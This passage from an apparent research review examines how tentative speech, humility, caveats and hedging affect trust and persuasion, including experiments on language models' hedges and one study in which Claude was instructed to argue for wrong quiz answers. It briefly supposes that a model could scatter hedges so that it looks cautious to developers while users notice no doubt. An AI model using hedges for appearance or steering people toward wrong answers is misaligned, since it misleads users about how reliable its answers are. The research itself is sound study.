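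The finding goes against the incongruity hypothesis, because speakers did better when their style matched their status. It also suggests that tentative speech may work because listeners dislike people who seem to claim more status than the listeners think they have. Loyd and colleagues suggest that low-status experts who want to speak forcefully first make sure listeners know about their expertise.

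In *Gender, Language, and Influence*, Carli (1990) observed pairs of people discussing a topic they disagreed on. Women spoke more tentatively than men only when their partner was a man. Women who spoke tentatively had more influence on men, and less on women, than women who did not. How tentatively men spoke did not affect their influence.

The women in these discussions chose their own words, so the tentative ones may have differed in other ways, perhaps by listening more. Carli's second study removed this problem by playing 120 people a recorded argument for charging students to use college buses, an unpopular proposal. The speaker was a man or a woman and spoke either tentatively or assertively. Again, the tentative woman persuaded men more and women less than the assertive woman did, and the man's style made no difference.

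Men also liked the tentative woman more. According to The Independent, Carli told a meeting that men saw assertive women as more competent but less likeable. If so, looking competent did not give these women more influence over men.

*If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!* (Bongiorno, Bain and David, 2014) reported nearly the opposite result. In the first study, 167 people recruited through an Australian university read a speech by a fictional senator who wanted to cut carbon emissions by 50% by 2020. The tentative version added "um", "ah" and phrases such as "I think that". In the second study, which followed Carli's method more closely, 66 people listened to a student advocate argue for a 25% rise in tuition fees.

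In both studies, tentative women had less influence than assertive women and less than tentative men. Male and female participants reacted similarly. Men again lost no measurable influence by being tentative, although readers noticed the style. On a nine-point scale that combined dominance, forcefulness and confidence, they rated assertive senators 6.46 and tentative ones 3.39.

Bongiorno and colleagues think attitudes changed between the two sets of experiments. In their view, men who once disapproved of assertive women had come to accept them, and both sexes now penalized women who seemed too weak to lead. This may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The speakers in the later experiments held leadership roles, and those experiments took place in Australia.

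The groups were also small. Carli's recordings had about 15 listeners for each combination of speaker's gender, style and listener's gender, and the tuition experiment had about eight. Its key result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .048; the usual threshold is .05). With samples this small, a modest loss of influence among tentative men could easily go undetected.

Another possibility is that the effect depends on which group membership people have in mind. A male and a female student talking together might think of themselves as a man and a woman or as two students, and psychologists call the identity they have in mind salient. Reid, Keerie and Palomares (2003), in *Language, Gender Salience, and Social Influence*, had 42 such pairs discuss a controversial issue after making either gender or student identity salient. Women used more tentative language than men only when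 gender was salient. Women who used more tentative language had more influence on men, but only when student identity was salient. They argue that tentative language from women influences men when it unconsciously confirms men's advantages in society.

In *Gender, Language, and Social Influence*, Reid, Palomares and colleagues (2009) played 267 people a recording of a woman who spoke either tentatively or assertively. They led some listeners to think of her as a woman and others to think of her as a college student. Men were more open to the tentative recording when they thought of her as a woman. When they thought of her as a student, they found the assertive version more persuasive. For women, neither the speaker's style nor how they thought of her made a detectable difference.

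The two studies are hard to reconcile because thinking about student identity went with a benefit from tentative speech in the first and a disadvantage in the second. The first used live conversations between people who shared that identity, and the second used a recording of a stranger with a label, so either difference might matter. There is some evidence that tentative women can persuade men more, but not enough to predict when. Tentative speech did not help men persuade anyone, or help women persuade other women, in any of these experiments.

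### Work that requires cooperation

Tentative speech can also make someone look like a good colleague. In *The power of powerless speech*, Fragale (2006) asked people to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank 12 items, such as a mirror and a map, by how useful they would be. Participants then discussed their rankings by computer with a scripted program that they believed was another participant. The program disagreed with them about nearly every item.

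The program wrote "The flashlight needs to be rated higher" to some participants and "Do you think the flashlight should maybe be rated higher?" to others. Participants then read about a second task, in which groups of four would decide on pay rises for employees. Some expected the group members to work separately, and others expected them to work together. They rated how much status and respect their partner should have in the new group, and how strongly they would recommend the partner as its leader.

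When members were going to work separately, the assertive partner scored about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale. When they were going to work together, the tentative partner scored about 0.5 points higher. The change between the two settings was statistically significant (*p* = .014), but neither difference was significant by itself (*p* = .073 and .089). Fragale found the same reversal in a second study of 56 people, which varied the organization's culture instead of giving explicit instructions about how to work.

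The likely reason is that people want different qualities in different colleagues. Participants found the tentative partner friendlier than the assertive one (4.8 against 3.1) but less assertive (4.6 against 6.3). They also tended to expect the tentative partner to perform better when working together and worse when working separately, and these expectations largely accounted for the status they gave.

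*The power of powerless speech*, an article from Fragale's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes tentative speech as "much more effective" in teamwork. That overstates a half-point difference that could have arisen by chance. Participants may also have been put off by the assertive partner more than drawn to the tentative one. The assertive partner's scripted message about the flashlight ended with an order, "Put it higher", and Fragale did not include a partner who was direct without being bossy.

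Gaining status is different from persuading people. Fragale defines status as how prominent, respected and influential other group members consider someone, so a person who gains it may well have more influence later. But a group can want a considerate leader and still think that leader is wrong about where the flashlight should rank. Participants could revise their rankings after the discussion, which could have shown whether the tentative partner changed their minds, but Fragale analyzed status and expected performance instead.

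The scripts would have been a poor test of tone in any case, because the claims in them also differed, as they did in the two parking-fee speeches. The assertive partner called the flashlight "the only reliable night signaling device", while the tentative partner said it might be "a pretty reliable" one.

### Where an AI model might fit

None of these experiments asked people to judge a speaker they knew to be an AI model. Fragale's participants talked to a computer program, but Fragale excluded the 12 who suspected this. Applying the results to AI is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on what users take the model to be.

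If users see a model as an expert, the best guide is the large replication by Løhre and colleagues, which suggests that the model would lose a little influence by sounding unsure. The dean's tag questions point to a different benefit. A model might recommend selling an old car after a repair quote and add, "That's more than the car is worth, isn't it?" A user who trusts the model's competence might stop to compare the figures, which would help the user tell good advice from bad without necessarily increasing the model's influence overall. A user who already doubts the model might take the question as a further sign that it is unsure. Models rarely write tag questions, though. They more often end with an open question, such as "Does that fit your situation?", which may work differently.

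Users who see the model as a tool probably care little about its status or manners. They might read a hedge like a warning light, as information about whether the output is reliable. If so, hedging should make them rely on the output less, especially where the model hedges most. Whether that helps them depends on how well the hedging matches the output's actual reliability.

A model that works with someone for hours on a report or a program is more like the teammate in Fragale's research. Modest wording might make the model more pleasant to work with, so the user might give it a larger role. The user could then come to rely on it more over several weeks, even if no single claim became more convincing. Experiments that measure opinions after one message would not detect this change.

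AI assistants may most closely resemble the low-status experts in the study by Loyd and colleagues. An assistant often knows more than the user about the subject, yet it takes instructions and has no standing of its own. If users regard it as a knowledgeable subordinate, they may resent a commanding tone and accept the same advice more readily when it is worded modestly. This is probably the best argument in this research for expecting deferential wording to increase a model's influence. But it rests on one experiment with human experts, and users may not feel that software can overstep its rank.

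Research on gender is even less useful for predicting how users will react to a tentative AI model. A voice assistant that sounds like a woman might prompt some of the reactions observed by Carli and by Bongiorno and colleagues, but those reactions point in opposite directions. A text chatbot with a neutral name gives users few gender cues to react to.

The same person may also see a model differently from one request to the next. In a single conversation, they might use it as a tool to convert currencies, consult it as an expert about a rash, and treat it as a partner in drafting a speech. The phrase "I might be wrong" could make them rely less on the medical answer and find the model more agreeable to write with.

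## Trust in sources that admit their limits

When a source admits a limit, it gives people a reason to doubt it, but it may also give them a reason to trust it. An adviser who says "I haven't seen the car" can seem honest, because the admission gives up some authority and someone who only wanted to win the argument would probably have kept quiet. The adviser can also seem well-meaning, for warning the listener where the advice might fail, and careful, for having thought about what the advice rests on. In experiments, people often find such sources more honest and well-meaning, but they seldom believe the claims more, and some admissions make them believe the claims less.

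### Humble and arrogant scientists

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,034 people in the United States. They measured trustworthiness as a mix of expertise, benevolence (concern for other people's well-being) and integrity, and expected intellectual humility to improve all three. They reasoned that scientists who can recognize their mistakes should do better research, that people associate humility with kindness, and that humble scientists seem less likely to have a personal or political agenda.

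In the first study, a survey of 298 people, those who thought scientists were humble also tended to find them trustworthy (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match) and to accept the evidence on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. But people may see scientists as humble because they already trust them.

The second study was an experiment. The 317 participants read an article about a fictional scientist, Susan Moore, who was researching treatments for long COVID. The neutral version described only the research and its findings. The humble version added remarks such as a colleague's comment that Moore was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said that Moore was "not afraid to assert what she knows". The average ratings were:

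| Description of the scientist | Trustworthiness | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Humble | 6.43 | 4.85 |
| Neutral | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Arrogant | 5.62 | 4.45 |

The arrogant description lowered both ratings by 0.55 points compared with the neutral one. The humble description raised trustworthiness by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .078). Belief was 0.15 points lower than with the neutral description, a difference that could easily be chance. Koetke and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. These favoured a real difference in trust by a little under four to one, and no difference in belief by about four to one. The humble description may have made Moore seem slightly more trustworthy, but it did not measurably increase belief in the findings.

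A third study, in which 369 people read about a psychologist who recommended talking across political divides, found a clearer gain in trust. The humble psychologist scored 6.46 for trust, the neutral one 5.98 and the arrogant one 5.33. Belief in the research again barely changed, scoring 4.54, 4.36 and 4.17, and only the gap between the humble and arrogant versions was statistically significant. Readers of the humble version also said they were more likely to follow the advice than readers of the neutral version (5.03 against 4.50), but this difference was just short of significance.

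In the fourth study, 36% of people who read about a humble climate scientist asked for information about switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of those who read about an arrogant one. The researchers had dropped the neutral version by then, so the gap could come from readers liking humility, disliking arrogance or both. An earlier experiment on doctors, which Koetke and colleagues cite, has the same problem because it compared "very humble" doctors with "not humble" ones.

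The descriptions changed how kind and honest the scientist seemed more than how capable. In the long COVID study, they accounted for about 19% of the variation in ratings of Moore's benevolence and 13% for integrity, but only 6% for expertise. This may be why trust rose without a rise in belief, since a kind and honest scientist can still be wrong about a treatment.

### Scientists' own words

In those experiments the article described the scientist's humility, so the scientist did not have to express it. A chatbot usually has no colleague to vouch for it, so the fifth study by Koetke and colleagues, which varied what the scientist said, is closer to the case of an AI model.

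The researchers first asked specialists in intellectual humility how scientists could express it. They then wrote four versions of an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media, and showed one version to each of 679 people chosen to match the US census. In one version the scientist showed personal humility, for example by admitting to a wrong prediction and a change of mind. In others the scientist explained the limits of the study's methods or of its results. The fourth was neutral. Readers rated the scientist's humility on a five-point scale and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale:

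| What the scientist expressed | Humility | Trustworthiness | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing humble (neutral) | 3.70 | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 3.97 | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 3.82 | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 3.93 | 6.28 | 4.89 |

None of the humble versions increased belief, and belief fell significantly when the scientist explained the limits of the methods or the results. Overall trust did not differ significantly between versions, though it may have had little room to rise because every average was already above 6 out of 7. When the researchers analyzed the parts of trust separately, the versions affected ratings of benevolence and integrity but not expertise.

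Admitting the limits of the results seems to have both raised and lowered belief. It made the scientist look humbler, and the researchers estimated that this raised belief by about 0.10 points. Since belief ended up 0.50 points lower than in the neutral version, the admission must have lowered it by about 0.60 points in other ways, most obviously by showing readers that the results were weaker than they might have assumed.

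Koetke and colleagues say that these admissions backfired, which is fair if the goal is to get people to believe the research. But readers who learn that a finding may not apply to everyone have good reason to believe it less, and the experiment could not measure how much less they should believe it.

Personal humility did not reduce trust, perhaps because a scientist who has dropped a failed prediction now holds a view that has survived a test. The scientist in that interview also went beyond humble wording and reported changing their mind in response to evidence. A model that says "I could be wrong" and then repeats its advice has not changed its view.

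### Humility outside science

Swain, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between trust and humility*, reviewed 56 works from management, psychology, medicine and education. They conclude that humility generally builds trust, but the results are inconsistent. They did not calculate an average effect and recommend doing so once there are enough suitable studies.

More than half of the 56 works concern management and leadership. In a typical study, employees report how humble their boss is and how much they trust that boss. Such surveys cannot show which came first, and Swain and colleagues say that trust might make a leader seem humbler. Only ten of the works included an experiment, and some of those measured humility as a personality trait instead of varying it.

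These surveys also measure more than modest speech. The most common questionnaire, which 18 of the works used, covers admitting mistakes, appreciating other people's strengths and being willing to learn from them. A boss who scores well has probably acted on employees' suggestions as well as sounding modest. Employees may trust that boss for acting on their suggestions, in which case the surveys give little reason to expect the same trust from tone alone.

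The evidence on intellectual humility in particular is thin. In their review, Swain and colleagues cite two works as showing that humility leads to trust. One is a theoretical essay and the other is the research by Koetke and colleagues, so the review adds no experiment independent of that research. It also lists two studies that found no overall link.

Humility sometimes does harm. According to the review, followers may doubt that a humble leader is decisive enough, especially when time is short, and may see the leader as a hypocrite if they think the humility is an act. Users who assume a company trained its model to sound modest could react similarly. Swain and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether humility builds trust online as well as it does face to face.

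### Caveats and vague hedges

A caveat identifies a weakness in the evidence, such as a small sample, whereas a vague hedge, such as "this may be right", signals doubt without explaining it. A model that recommends selling an old car might add the caveat "I'm going only by its age, and I haven't seen an inspection report." The user then knows what would improve the advice, and the model would look unreasonable if it ignored a mechanic's report the user supplied. If the model had said only "I could be wrong", the user would have nothing to check, and the model would not have committed itself to anything.

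van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, make a related distinction. Direct uncertainty concerns a fact or number, and a speaker can express it precisely ("repairs will cost $200 to $400") or loosely ("repairs might cost about $300"). Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind the claim, which is the usual subject of a caveat.

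Leaving out caveats can have serious consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. The original intelligence assessments had expressed doubts, but the public version omitted them or did not make them clear enough. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction, and an official inquiry called the missing warnings "a serious weakness". Caveats would rightly have made the dossier less persuasive.

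The best-known evidence that caveats can raise trust comes from a 2008 experiment by communication researcher Jakob Jensen. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that college students read news articles about cancer research, such as whether lycopene (a pigment in tomatoes) prevents prostate cancer. The articles contained either many caveats or very few, and attributed them either to the scientist who did the research or to an outside scientist. Students rated the journalists and the scientists who did the research as more trustworthy when those scientists supplied the caveats. Ratings of the scientists' expertise did not change.

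The result has held up only in part. When researchers repeated the experiment with people recruited in shopping malls, caveats from the scientist improved the journalist's credibility but not the scientist's. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research* (Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, 2011), a larger experiment with 1,082 people and four news stories, found that caveats made readers less fatalistic about cancer, a benefit that has little to do with persuasion. The 2008 experiment was also about trust in people, so students who thought better of the scientist may still have doubted that lycopene works.

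A caveat can also be so strong that it leaves little reason to listen. In a German experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni discuss, a scientist estimated the rate of long COVID at 13% and then called the figure "of limited significance". Participants trusted this scientist less than one who gave no caveat, but did not rate the scientist as less honest, caring or competent.

The evidence on vague hedges is more neutral than research on powerless speech would suggest. Several studies in Gretton and Mastroianni's review found that words such as "might" and "could" had no effect on trust in the source. One found that casual hedges such as "sort of" made a worse impression than no hedge, but only among people who scored lower on a test of scientific reasoning. The word "may" had no such effect. This fits Oba and Berger's finding that the choice of hedge matters a good deal.

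General reminders that nobody knows everything do not seem to help. In another experiment, people in Spain read a health ministry message about an imaginary flu outbreak and a vaccine. They trusted the ministry less when the message expressed uncertainty, even if it added that knowledge of health risks is never perfect. A standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is similarly general, since it applies equally to every answer.

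### Numbers and words

People react differently to a numerical range and a sentence about uncertainty. In the first experiment of van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text said only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third said that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, the average ratings were:

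| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Adding a range made readers see the number as less certain but did not significantly lower trust in the number or the source. The sentence lowered trust in both. Across four pooled experiments with 4,249 participants, the sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21, compared with 0.15 and 0.03 for the range.

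The second experiment casts doubt on one possible explanation, that a range shows the error is small (about 5% either way for unemployment) whereas "somewhat" leaves readers to imagine a large one. Doubling or halving the range, or replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot", had no reliable effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers apparently noticed that the number was uncertain but paid little attention to how uncertain it was.

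Readers can also miss a hedge. Placing the word "estimated" before a figure did not lower trust or make the figure seem less certain. A model could fill an answer with such words and appear cautious to its developers without its users noticing any doubt.

The results for ranges held up outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Those who read that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% thought it less certain than those who read only that it was 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the other group did.

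Advisers can likewise express uncertainty without seeming unsure of themselves. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In some of these, people predicted the results of that day's sports games after receiving advice based on betting markets. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think". Separately, the researchers made the advice itself uncertain by giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them "more likely" to win, or giving a range for the points in a basketball game.

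Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to those who gave probabilities or ranges or called an outcome "more likely". When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. A likely reason is that nobody can know who will win a baseball game. A figure like "57%" describes the game, but an adviser who says "I am not sure" might know less than other people.

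The results have some exceptions. Participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser said "probably". According to the business school site INSEAD Knowledge, they also preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones close to 50%. An adviser who is honest about a close contest may therefore still lose some approval. The results also do not support the claim that experts gain influence by sounding unsure, which failed in the large replication by Løhre and colleagues.

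Later experiments also measured whether people followed uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. Participants then chose between the adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, they chose the adviser's forecast at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, although not every increase was statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence that admitting uncertainty can increase influence, because it concerns reliance and not just trust.

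The benefit probably depends on the width of the range and on the source. Gretton and Mastroianni cite an experiment in which people estimating quantities such as the calories in food relied more on narrow ranges than on wide ranges or single figures. In another experiment, on the side effects of an acne drug, giving a range made the messenger less credible than giving a single figure. A narrow range did not reduce credibility when it came from a local doctor, but it did when it came from a drug company.

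### After a mistake

Caution can protect a source's credibility if people later discover an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first experiment, 48 students read a transcript in which an important witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain (reported in Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). In half of the transcripts, the witness made a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room.

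Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made a mistake, and less credible when both did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then favoured the uncertain one.

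The researchers think people were judging how well calibrated the witnesses were. Without other information, people assume that a confident speaker has good reason to be confident. Once they find a confident error, they conclude that the speaker's confidence is a poor guide and start to doubt the rest of the testimony. An error the witness was unsure about doesn't lead them to that conclusion. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion in two further experiments with opposing witnesses. Whom people believed in the end depended on whether the witness's confidence had been justified, and not on confidence or accuracy alone.

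Confidence became a disadvantage here, whereas in the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues it stopped helping advisers once participants learned the answers.

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 participants to choose a partner for a quiz about facial expressions, both before and after learning how the candidates had scored. The partner's score would affect their chances of winning $50. Half of the participants read statements from two candidates. One claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round, and the other expected to have scored below average. At first, 68% of these 222 participants chose the confident candidate. After learning that both had scored below average, 60% chose the cautious one.

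On a six-point scale of how desirable each partner seemed, the confident candidate's rating fell from 4.39 to 2.80, while the cautious candidate's stayed at 3.19. The cautious candidate's modest prediction was also accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that modesty would protect someone who is habitually modest regardless of the facts.

The other 222 participants watched videos in which the confident candidate made no claim about the practice round but leaned back, looked up and spoke in a firm voice. After the bad news, 67% chose this candidate, compared with 69% before. Tenney and colleagues argue that people can punish a false claim more easily than a confident manner, because a low score doesn't directly contradict someone's posture. They found the same pattern with a different quiz and with female candidates. A chatbot's fluent prose and exact figures might also convey confidence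 without any claim about its accuracy. If so, users might keep trusting it after it makes mistakes, although these experiments did not test written style.

An experiment reviewed by Gretton and Mastroianni found a similar effect in public health messages. A government representative told people how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, either with near certainty or while acknowledging doubt. Acknowledging doubt did not necessarily lower trust at first. When participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had been told, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty.

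Caution can protect a source in this way only if people discover the mistake. Until they did, they favored the confident witness and the confident quiz partner, and users often have no convenient way to check a chatbot's answer. The uncertain witnesses had also expressed doubt about the specific testimony that turned out to be wrong. If a model ends every answer with "I could be wrong", the disclaimer doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it might soften a user's reaction to an error without having helped the user anticipate it.

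## How hedging by language models changes reliance

When a language model hedges, people usually rely on its answer a little less and look for mistakes a little more. Whether they end up better informed depends on which answers the model hedges and whether people can check them. Experiments have found little sign that hedging some answers leads people to assume the others are safe, although the arithmetic behind that worry is sound.

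### Doubt in a medical search engine

In an early experiment in September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory (*I’m Not Sure, But*, 2024). Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the AI answers were wrong.

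One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers, so its agreement rate shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
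|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two doubtful versions did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that saying "I" matters. If it does, the likely reason is that people take "I'm not sure" as doubt about the search engine and "it's not clear" as doubt about the medical evidence. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar difference with human advisers.

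Random hedges improved accuracy even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Checking can reveal that an answer is wrong, and it usually only takes extra time when the answer is correct. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to participants accepting fewer wrong answers.

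The benefit of expressing doubt depended on how often the search engine was wrong. Half of its answers were wrong, and participants who never saw it did best. If a model were right 95% of the time, doubt expressed at random would mostly lead people to check correct answers. First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the search engine again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain answers), although they rated it about as trustworthy.

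### Looking for mistakes in a model's reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied whether tone affects how well people spot errors. Each of the 800 participants judged one case, which presented a moral situation in a picture and a short text, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The researchers left the reasoning sound in some cases and inserted a single error in the others, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

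The study also varied the wording of the reasoning. Hedged reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral reasoning used milder markers such as "likely" and "suggests", and confident reasoning used "definitely" or "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

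| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made participants significantly less likely to report an error. The evidence that hedging helped is weaker, because the 3.4-point gap between hedged and neutral wording could easily be due to chance.

The percentages in the table also seem to include participants who read sound reasoning. Participants reported an error in 39% of cases with a missing step, 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% of cases with an invented detail. These figures average 58%, well above any percentage in the table. Participants also reported an error in 15.5% of sound cases, so some of the extra reports under hedged wording may have been false alarms. However, Park and colleagues say that tone made the most difference for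 missing steps, which were the hardest errors to notice.

Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, and the researchers conclude that people can scrutinize an argument less without endorsing it more. A simpler explanation may be that the effect on agreement was far too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Among participants who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their agreement with the verdict 3.30 on average, and those who missed it rated theirs 4.08. If an extra 10% of participants noticed an error, average agreement should fall by only about 0.08 points, the same as the gap between the hedged and confident versions.

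Unlike those of the scanner experiment, these results fit Petty and Briñol's view that doubt leads to closer scrutiny, perhaps because written hedges without "ums" leave the reasoning easy enough to follow. However, the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which an ordinary user may never consider.

In everyday use, the effect on checking looks small. After adjusting for topic, length and model, Biswas and Lin found that uncertain wording raised the ratio of checking to accepting by 10%, and of challenging to accepting by 4%. In technical conversations, the ratio of challenging to accepting was 14% lower when the model sounded uncertain. Someone asking for help with a broken program may be more inclined to ask a further question than to dispute an answer that is already worded as uncertain. The transcripts also don't show whether people looked the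 answer up elsewhere, the kind of checking that seemed to help participants in the medical experiment.

### Hedges in different languages

The same person can treat a hedge differently depending on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this 30 times in each language, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

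People relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whether the answers expressed certainty or doubt. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so they may read a hedge as politeness rather than a warning. Models seem to hedge more in Japanese too. When Rathi and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to state its confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, a much higher share than in English. A developer who counted hedges might think the Japanese version was safer, even though its readers gave each hedge less weight.

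Wrong answers that sound certain are the most obvious danger. The researchers estimated how often people would rely on one:

over-reliance risk = (share of confident answers that are wrong) × (share of confident answers that people rely on)

For GPT-4o, the estimates were:

| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Reliance on confident answers | Over-reliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
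| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

These figures apply only to answers that the model worded confidently, so they don't show how often speakers of each language would be misled overall. In addition, the error rates come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography questions. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people would be equally trusting in both settings and cannot tell a wrong confident answer from a right one.

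Readers relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is", than on emphatic ones. This agrees with Teigen and Juanchich's finding that explicitly claiming certainty can make a statement less convincing. A model's answers therefore don't need to sound emphatic for people to rely on them, and leaving out the hedge may increase reliance more.

### Models and people as persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's influence with that of people who had money at stake. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and the quiz taker didn't know which. Quiz takers earned bonuses for correct answers, and human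 persuaders earned them when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

Liu and colleagues compared how well Claude and human persuaders could sway people taking a quiz. Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek v3, a second model tested in a follow-up.

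The link between people's hedging and their losing is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the hedges and the persuaders differed in many other ways. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and gave more detail. In the researchers' analysis, how often persuaders hedged did not predict whether quiz takers followed them, but their use of emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "totally" did. Greater expressed conviction may therefore explain the result better than a lack of hedges.

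Even the evidence on emphatic words is tentative. The analysis was exploratory and relied on word lists that ignored context. "About", "should" and "would" always counted as hedges, and the list of emphatic words left out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample conversations. DeepSeek used the listed emphatic words more often than Claude did but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

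Claude's advantage also shrank with experience. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each later question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1%, down from 60.0%). This resembles the courtroom experiments by Tenney and colleagues, in which a confident witness lost credibility after an error. Perhaps the human persuaders' hedges protected them from a similar loss, but their shorter, less repetitive messages could also have made them seem less suspicious.

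### Hedged answers and the answers around them

If a model hedges some of its answers, the absence of a hedge can become a signal too. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and hedges 30 of them. The error rate among the answers without hedges is:

error rate of unhedged answers = (wrong answers − hedged wrong answers) ÷ (all answers − hedged answers)

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, a model gets 20 wrong and hedges 30. If 15 of the wrong answers are hedged, 5 of the 70 unhedged answers are wrong, or about 7%. A reader can then rely on the unhedged answers more than on the model's answers in general. If the model hedges at random, about 6 of the wrong answers should be hedged. That leaves 14 errors among the 70 unhedged answers, which is the same 20% error rate as for the full set.

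| | Hedges mostly on errors | Hedges at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 30 hedged answers | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Wrong among the 70 unhedged answers | 5 (7%) | 14 (20%) |
| Errors that a trusting reader expects among the 70 | 5 (7%) | 5 (7%) |

A reader who thinks the hedges are informative expects about 7% of the unhedged answers to be wrong in either case. If the hedges are random, nearly three times as many are wrong. The same reader would have been warier of those 70 answers if the model had never hedged. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a real model's hedges match its actual uncertainty, and therefore which column it resembles.

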